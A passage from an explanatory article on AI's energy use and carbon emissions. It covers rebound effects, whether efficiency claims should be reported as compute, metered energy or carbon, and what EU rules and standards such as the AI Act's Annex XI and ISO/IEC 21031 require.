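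The governance test is stricter, because Gujral and colleagues require binding limits on energy, water and materials before they accept that a system is sustainable. Such limits would help to guarantee a lower total, but totals can stabilise without them, as data centres' electricity use did between 2010 and 2018. A forecast that fails this test is therefore less certain, but not necessarily wrong.

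Gujral and colleagues also say that a claim "begins to function as greenwashing" if it fails the tests for burden shifting and governance but still presents the system as sustainable. They avoid inferring motives. A paper that claims only that its model uses 30% less energy per run does not present the model as sustainable, so it does not need to pass all five tests.

### What has happened since

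Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, according to the company figures that Gujral and colleagues cite. Google also reported getting over six times as much computing power from each unit of electricity as five years earlier, an average improvement of about 43% a year. If efficiency improved at that rate in 2024, the data centres delivered roughly 80% more computing than in 2023.

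Data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024, after their consumption had grown 12% a year for five years, according to IEA data reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA estimates that they used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. In April 2026 it projected 950 TWh for 2030, almost the same as the 945 TWh in its *Energy demand from AI* a year earlier. It expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030.

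This growth came while energy per AI task was falling at least tenfold a year, by the IEA's estimate. Major providers reported three times as many active users as a year before, and people also used AI for more energy-intensive tasks. Video generation, reasoning and tasks for AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

These figures make the plateau prediction look unlikely, though none of them tests it directly, since it concerns only training emissions and could still come true by 2030. If electricity use in AI-focused data centres triples, training emissions can stay at their 2025 level only if training's share of that electricity, multiplied by the electricity's carbon intensity, falls by two thirds. That would happen if, for example, training's share halved and the carbon intensity fell by a third. A plateau is possible under those conditions,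 but it would not result from efficiency alone.

### How much growth efficiency causes

Rising electricity use does not measure rebound, because some of the growth would have happened anyway. Suppose a service used 100 GWh last year. This year each task takes half the energy, people run three times as many tasks, and the service uses 150 GWh. The rebound depends on how many tasks people would have run without the efficiency gain:

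| Tasks without the gain | Energy without the gain | Expected energy with the gain | Actual energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last year | 100 GWh | 50 GWh | 150 GWh | 200% |
| Twice as many | 200 GWh | 100 GWh | 150 GWh | 50% |
| Three times as many | 300 GWh | 150 GWh | 150 GWh | 0% |

The same total electricity use could result from Jevons' paradox or occur without any rebound, because rising incomes, better models and competition between companies also increase use. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes in its model that a 1% rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 1.6% to 2%, while a 1% fall in price raises it by only 0.2% to 0.7%. The model takes these figures from other services, not from measurements of AI use.

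The response to price is called the price elasticity of demand. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, explain that Jevons' paradox requires an elasticity above 1, if prices fall in line with costs. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects several estimates for rented cloud computers. If the price and the energy per task both fell by 30%, those elasticities would imply:

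| Elasticity | Where the estimate comes from | Change in total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cloud computers at varying and fixed prices | −16% | 46% |
| 0.63 to 0.94 | Several groups of cloud computers | −12% to −2% | 59% to 93% |
| 1.2 | Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 | +7% | 125% |

Most of the estimates imply a large rebound, but not one large enough to increase total energy use (Jevons' paradox). None of them is for AI models or for computing in general.

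Demirer and colleagues studied language models directly, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy the same open model from competing providers. They estimate a price elasticity of demand of 1.11 for an individual provider. But when a provider cuts its price, some of the customers it gains come from its rivals, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be smaller, and Demirer and colleagues read their result as evidence against Jevons' paradox in the short run.

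The long-run effect on total energy use is uncertain, because companies take time to decide how to use a cheaper technology. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, but the average price that buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant as they moved to better models. If the better models use more energy per token, they offset some of the efficiency gain, and counting tokens would miss that part of the rebound.

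*State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that demand responds little to price overall, but that total use of some very cheap models rose sharply. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while prices fell relative to quality. Its analysis could not establish even the direction of the price effect, because developers give more complex work to more capable models.

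Shortages can also cause a rebound that these elasticities don't measure. The IEA describes bottlenecks in chips and grid connections. If a data centre has a 100-megawatt connection and a queue of customers, a more efficient model lets it serve more of them, but it will probably still use all 100 megawatts. Almost all of the energy saving then disappears until capacity catches up with demand.

### Energy and carbon totals

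Rebound also reduces savings expressed as carbon. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the laboratory's expected saving of 3,600 kWh a year corresponds to 1,440 kg of emissions. If it does twelve runs instead of ten, the savings fall to 1,920 kWh and 768 kg, so rebound has cancelled 47% of both. Using marginal intensities or accounting for an emissions cap could change the carbon figure, but the laboratory would still need to know how many runs it would have done without the new method.

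A cleaner grid can lower total carbon even when rebound raises total energy. Fifteen runs at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour would emit 630 kg, compared with 4,800 kg for the original ten at 400 grams. But the original ten would have emitted only 600 kg on the cleaner grid, even with the old method.

The laboratory can still claim that its method uses 840 kWh per run where the old one used 1,200, whether it does ten runs or fifty. To claim that the method lowers its total energy use or emissions, it would also have to show how the method changed the number of runs.

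## Which measure an efficiency claim should use

The laboratory can state its saving per run as 30% fewer operations, 360 kWh of energy or 144 kg of emissions. Researchers disagree about which figure to publish, partly because they need it for different purposes. Those choosing between two training methods want a comparison that will hold on other machines, while those adding up a university's emissions want a total for the machines and electricity it actually used.

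Most researchers who report anything report compute. *Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in ML Research* (Chiu, 2026) examined 1,000 papers from ICML 2025. Of these, 57.3% gave details of compute, 9.0% of energy and 5.9% of carbon, and fewer than 2% gave all three. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* used a language model to check all 5,285 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025. About 40% reported how much compute their methods needed, and about 1% mentioned any environmental impact. The 5.9% and the 1% are hard to reconcile, since mentioning an impact is easier than giving a carbon figure, but in both reviews papers reported carbon far less often than compute.

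### Four criteria

Four questions help in choosing a measure:

1. Does the number reflect the method, or does it also reflect where and on what machine someone ran it?
2. Can another laboratory reproduce it?
3. Can researchers measure it well?
4. Does it track something people care about, such as cost, electricity demand or global warming?

| | Reflects the method | Reproducible | Measurable | Tracks what people care about |
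|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, apart from the software | Yes, if the counting rules are clear | Yes, by calculation | Only loosely |
| Energy | Partly, since it depends on the hardware and settings | Yes, on similar hardware | Yes, with a meter | Yes for electricity bills and demand, partly for climate |
| Carbon | Least, since it also depends on the grid and the accounting rule | Only with the energy and carbon intensity | Only in part, since carbon intensity is an estimate | Yes for climate |

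The first and last criteria conflict. An operation count is independent of its surroundings because it leaves out chips and power stations, but these determine how much electricity a calculation uses and how much carbon it emits.

### The case for compute

Schwartz and colleagues want a measure that allows a fair comparison between models, so it should be stable across laboratories, times and hardware. They reject carbon because it depends on the local electricity supply, which changes even in one place. Electricity use avoids that problem but depends on the hardware. Running time depends on the hardware too, and on how many processor cores a job uses and what else the machine is doing. The number of parameters does not depend on hardware, but two models with the same number can need different amounts of calculation. An operation count meets their requirements. It assigns an amount of work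 to one addition and one multiplication, and calculates the work in every larger step from these.

The best argument for the count is that it separates progress in methods from progress in chips. Suppose the laboratory ran its old method on an old chip and its new method on one that uses a third of the energy per operation. Energy would fall by 77%, although the new method removed only 30% of the operations. The count would fall by 30% whichever chips were used. A student who couldn't afford the training run could also check the count from the model's design and the number of training steps.

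The main objection to counting operations is that models with equal counts can use very different amounts of energy. Fernandez and colleagues argue that a measure is informative only if it corresponds to the real-world quantity people want to account for. Schwartz and colleagues concede that their measure ignores memory use and that two implementations of the same model can do very different amounts of work. Rewarding low counts could even discourage methods that do extra arithmetic to avoid fetching data from memory. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* advises researchers to focus on reducing memory accesses rather than operations.

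Researchers also differ on whether to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation or two. If the laboratory counted each pair as one operation for its own method but used a baseline figure that counted it as two, a 30% saving would appear as 65%.

A count is most useful for comparing similar designs that run at the same numerical precision. Reporting it with an energy figure also helps readers tell whether a saving came from the method or from the machine.

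### The case for energy

Energy is a physical quantity that a meter can record. A kilowatt-hour is the same in Sweden and Texas, whatever certificates the data centre's owner has bought. Metered energy includes the effects of memory traffic, idle processors and inefficient software, which an operation count leaves out. Beyond climate, energy use also affects the electricity bill, the load on a grid connection and the battery life of a phone.

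Energy figures are also more useful than carbon figures for further calculation. A reader who knows how much energy a run used, and where and when, can calculate its emissions under any accounting rule. Calculating energy from emissions requires the carbon intensity of the electricity. An emission figure of 42 kg could mean 840 kWh at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour or 105 kWh at 400 grams.

The main objection to measuring energy, raised by Schwartz and colleagues, is that the result depends on hardware. A good method on an old chip can look worse than a poor method on a new one. Running both methods on the same machine makes the comparison fair, but the percentage saved may still differ on another machine. An 8-bit model, for example, can save energy on a busy server but use more on a quiet one. This variation is a reason to name the hardware and settings and, if possible, to test more than one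 chip. It is a weaker reason to prefer operation counts, because someone deciding whether to adopt a method needs to know if it saves energy only on some machines.

A more practical difficulty is that many researchers have no meter. Those who use a commercial model over the internet cannot even read a sensor on the chip. For them, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* suggests an estimate:

operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

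Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. Companies rarely publish how many their models have, so the paper assumes 50 billion for a leading model, based on the openly available DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also assumes 6.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour and 384 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour. By this method, the 210 billion tokens that an OpenAI engineer reportedly processed in a week took about 3,100 kWh and caused about 1,200 kg of emissions.

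The estimate works out to 0.053 joules per token. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules for a model with only 32 billion weights, even with large batches. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate includes the tokens a user sends, which usually take less energy than those the model writes. The paper behind the estimate presents its method only as a guide to the order of magnitude. The method cannot support a claim that one model uses 30% less energy than another, because its estimates differ only when the number of parameters or tokens differs.

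### The case for carbon

If the goal of making models efficient is to limit climate change, emissions are the harm, and other measures are substitutes for it. Energy use alone leaves out how much carbon is emitted per kilowatt-hour, which can matter most. In Chiu's comparison, the same 1,000 processor-hours emit 6 kg in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia. Few new training methods save nearly that much, yet a table of kilowatt-hours would not show the savings from moving a run to Quebec. Chiu therefore argues that nobody can call a method efficient without specifying "efficient at what".

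Carbon figures can also combine emissions from electricity and hardware manufacture, and researchers can add them up across many projects. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) proposes standard carbon and water reports for open models, with public dashboards that total the impact of each model and its derivatives. Such a total is more informative in carbon than in operations, because developers train the derivatives on different chips and grids.

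*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* reports that when papers left out their emissions, other people's estimates were too high by factors of 100 to 100,000. It recommends that authors publish their own emissions figures to prevent such errors and to encourage competition on something besides model quality.

The accuracy argument is sound, but it supports publishing energy as much as carbon. If "The Evolved Transformer" had reported the 7.5 MWh its search used, nobody would have needed to estimate the energy, at 656 MWh. A carbon figure alone would have corrected the carbon total without showing where the estimate had gone wrong.

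The main objection to using carbon is that it reflects much besides the method. The same 2022 paper compares OpenAI's GPT-3 with GLaM, a later Google model that uses at most 8% of its weights for each token. Training GLaM took 2.8 times less energy and emitted about 14 times less carbon. The remaining factor of about 5 comes from Google's data centre in Oklahoma, which had much cleaner electricity than the American data-centre average assumed for GPT-3, so the carbon figure is a worse measure of what GLaM's design saves than the energy figure. Newer chips also account for part of the energy saving. But GLaM was the better model, and the paper estimates that training it only to GPT-3's quality would have halved its energy use.

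Many carbon figures are also rough. *From Cradle to Cloud* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) finds that reporting on AI's environmental impact relies mostly on carbon estimates derived from coarse proxies. Chiu puts the error of the tracker Code Carbon at about 20% but accepts approximate figures because even imperfect data can show tenfold differences. That reasoning works well for compiling an inventory but is less helpful for assessing a claimed saving of 30%. If two estimates were each wrong by 20% in opposite directions, a true saving of 30% could appear as a 5% increase.

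Finally, comparing models by carbon can be unfair to researchers who cannot choose their electricity supply. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* acknowledges this problem, even though it recommends that conferences require a carbon figure from every paper. It adds that researchers with access only to older hardware face a similar disadvantage.

### Reporting energy and carbon together

Chiu proposes a compromise. Researchers would report total energy, carbon emissions, the carbon intensity of the grid, PUE and the region where the work ran. Conferences would begin with optional fields, then publish statistics on what authors report, and eventually expect full reports for large runs. To keep comparisons fair, researchers would also normalize carbon to a reference grid, which means calculating what a run would have emitted if everyone's electricity had the same carbon intensity:

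normalized carbon = energy × reference intensity

Suppose one group trains a model with the laboratory's old method on a clean grid, and another group uses the new method on a dirty one. With a reference intensity of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the figures are:

| | Energy | Grid's carbon intensity | Actual emissions | Normalized carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1,200 kWh | 50 g/kWh | 60 kg | 480 kg |
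| New method | 840 kWh | 600 g/kWh | 504 kg | 336 kg |

The new method looks more than eight times worse by actual emissions. Normalization removes the effect of the grids and shows a 30% saving. This always equals the energy saving, because normalized carbon is energy multiplied by a fixed reference intensity, which cancels in the comparison, as the fixed 400 grams did in *AI-CARE*. Normalizing helps readers who think in kilograms of carbon, and it stops a clean grid from making a wasteful method look good. But it adds no evidence about the method, and any error in the energy figure carries over unchanged.

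A normalized total that includes hardware manufacture is no longer a fixed multiple of energy, because the manufacturing share depends on how long the job occupied the machine. The information it adds to the energy figure comes from the running time and the hardware, not from the reference grid.

Normalization also corrects a problem with a training-efficiency score that *Beyond State-of-the-Art* recommends. The score, k, comes from fitting a curve to a model's accuracy as training proceeds:

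accuracy = A_max × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the running total of operations, joules or grams of carbon, A_max is the accuracy that the model approaches with unlimited training, and t₀ shifts the start of the curve. A model with a higher k approaches A_max at a lower t. If t is in grams, the same training run gets a k eight times higher on a grid at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour than on one at 400. If t is in joules or normalized grams, the run ranks the same on both grids.

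Calculating emissions with a reference grid does not correct for the extra energy that researchers' older chips use. Correcting for hardware in the same way would require assuming a fixed energy per operation, which would make the carbon figure an operation count multiplied by a constant.

A better solution is to publish the figures readers need to calculate the rest. Memmel, Menzen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Green AI with tensor networks*, recommend reporting several efficiency measures along with the hardware, so that readers can connect a gain to the algorithm that produced it. For a new training method, the most useful combination is probably the operation count, the metered energy, the hardware, and the place and dates of the runs. Readers can then see how much calculation the method removed and how much electricity that saved, and can work out the carbon emissions from the energy,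 place and dates.

### What rules and standards ask for

Existing rules and standards do not agree on a single measure:

| Rule or standard | Measure | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Compute and energy | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Software Carbon Intensity (ISO/IEC 21031) | Carbon per functional unit | Anyone who chooses to use it |
| AI Energy Score | Energy for a fixed set of queries | Models that someone enters for testing |
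| EU Directive 2024/825 | None in particular | Businesses that make environmental claims to consumers |

Under Annex XI of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must document the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption", but not carbon. A provider that does not know the energy consumption may base the figure on the computing resources, so it can comply with an energy figure that only restates compute. Regulators receive the documentation on request, so it does not help the public to check an efficiency claim.

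Whether a provider can leave the figure out is disputed. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance with the Act, has an exemption for missing energy data. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reports that Member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky complained that this exemption violates the Act. According to the European Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission had replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, whose recommendations do not bind the Commission, opened an inquiry in February 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that she closed it in October and encouraged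 the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data.

The EU has also not settled how to measure the energy. Standards bodies have yet to deliver the technical standards the Commission requested, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*. As part of a study, the Commission consulted developers on measurement until 15 May 2026 (MLex, *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026). The study could lead to a label covering both energy and emissions, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A separate EU scheme grades larger data centres from A to G on energy and water efficiency (CircleID, *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*). That grade applies to the building, so an inefficient model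 could run in an A-rated data centre.

The Green Software Foundation's specification became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in 2024. Its score is the emissions from electricity plus a share of embodied emissions, divided by the number of functional units. The standard uses location-based carbon intensity, so moving the software to a cleaner grid improves the score, but buying certificates or carbon offsets does not. This makes sense for the operator of a service, who can choose where it runs, but it makes the score less suitable for comparing methods unless they run on the same grid.

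Hugging Face's AI Energy Score compares models by the energy that graphics processors use for 1,000 queries. Every model runs on the same type of chip, which removes most of the effect of hardware differences, and the star rating doesn't require a carbon figure. However, the rating covers only energy use, so a five-star model may give worse answers than a three-star one.

EU Directive 2024/825 restricts what businesses can tell consumers, though it does not prescribe a measure. Member states must apply its rules from 27 September 2026. A company may not use a generic claim such as "green" or "energy efficient" unless it specifies the claim clearly in the same place or can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also may not present an improvement in one aspect of a product as an improvement in the whole product, so an AI company that cut only its training energy could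 not advertise an assistant that "uses 30% less energy". Nor could it use carbon offsets to claim that a product has a reduced or neutral effect on the climate. Research papers and sales to other businesses generally fall outside these rules, but being specific is sensible for them too.

### Rewriting the laboratory's claim

Suppose the laboratory moved to a cleaner grid when it adopted its new method, and announced:

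> Our green training method matches the baseline's accuracy and cuts compute by 30%, energy by 30% and carbon by 91%.

The energy figure comes from the operation count, and most of the carbon saving comes from the move. The claim also omits the task, the hardware and the baseline. After metering both methods, the laboratory could write:

> Our new method trains the same image classifier with 700 kWh of electricity per run, 30% less than the 1,000 kWh our previous method used. We measured electricity with a meter on the power supply of one server with eight H100 processors, and averaged five runs per method. Each method used the batch size and power limit that minimised its energy use. Average test accuracy was 84.0% with the new method and 84.1% with the old one, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for each. The best published alternative reached the same accuracy with 750 kWh on the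 same server. The figures exclude cooling, data preparation and the 875 kWh we used to tune the new method.

The energy figures are lower than the earlier 840 and 1,200 kWh because the meter covers only the server, not the building. Including the best published alternative makes the claim less impressive, but readers choosing between current methods need that comparison. From the tuning energy, readers can work out that three runs of the new method save enough energy to offset its tuning.

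The laboratory also has to justify calling the two accuracies equal. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* proposes a test for this as part of its search for the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job", the cheapest model that performs about as well as the best one. A model is acceptable if

A_best − A ≤ √(ΔA_best² + ΔA²)

where A is the model's accuracy and ΔA is its uncertainty. In the laboratory's case the difference is 0.1 points and the limit is 0.28, so the new method passes. The weakness of this test is that poor measurements make it easier to pass. With an uncertainty of 2 points for each method, a model that was 2.8 points worse would also count as equal. The laboratory should therefore decide in advance how much accuracy it would accept losing, and do enough runs to detect a loss of that size.

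If the laboratory has no meter, it can still make a useful claim:

> Our method reaches the same accuracy with 30% fewer operations and trains in 70 hours instead of 100 on the same server. We did not measure energy. If average power is the same for both methods, energy use also falls by 30%.

### When to add a carbon saving

The evidence that the laboratory needs depends on what it wants to claim about carbon:

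| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The energy saved corresponds to 144 kg of emissions per run. | PUE, location, and the source and year of the carbon intensity |
| The new run emitted 91% less than the old one. | The same for both runs, and what the old method would have emitted on the new grid |
| Each run prevents 144 kg of emissions. | Marginal intensity at the hours of the run, the effect of any emissions cap, and reason to think that the old run would otherwise have taken place |
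| The method lowers the laboratory's yearly emissions. | Yearly totals, and an estimate of how many runs the laboratory would have done without the method |

The first claim converts energy to carbon, and the laboratory can include it in a sentence as long as it gives the carbon intensity. If the laboratory makes the second claim, it should add that moving the old method to the clean grid would alone have cut emissions by 88%.

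A method can itself produce a carbon saving separate from its energy saving if it changes when or where the work can run. Suppose the new method can pause and resume with almost no extra energy, while the old one has to run without a break. By pausing when electricity is dirty, the new method might use its 840 kWh at an average of 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the old method uses 1,200 kWh at 400. Emissions would fall from 480 to 252 kg, or by 47.5%, while energy use would fall by 30%. To show this, the laboratory would have to meter the runs with their pauses, match the readings to hourly carbon intensities and give the old method its best possible start time. It would also need to report how much later the new runs finished.
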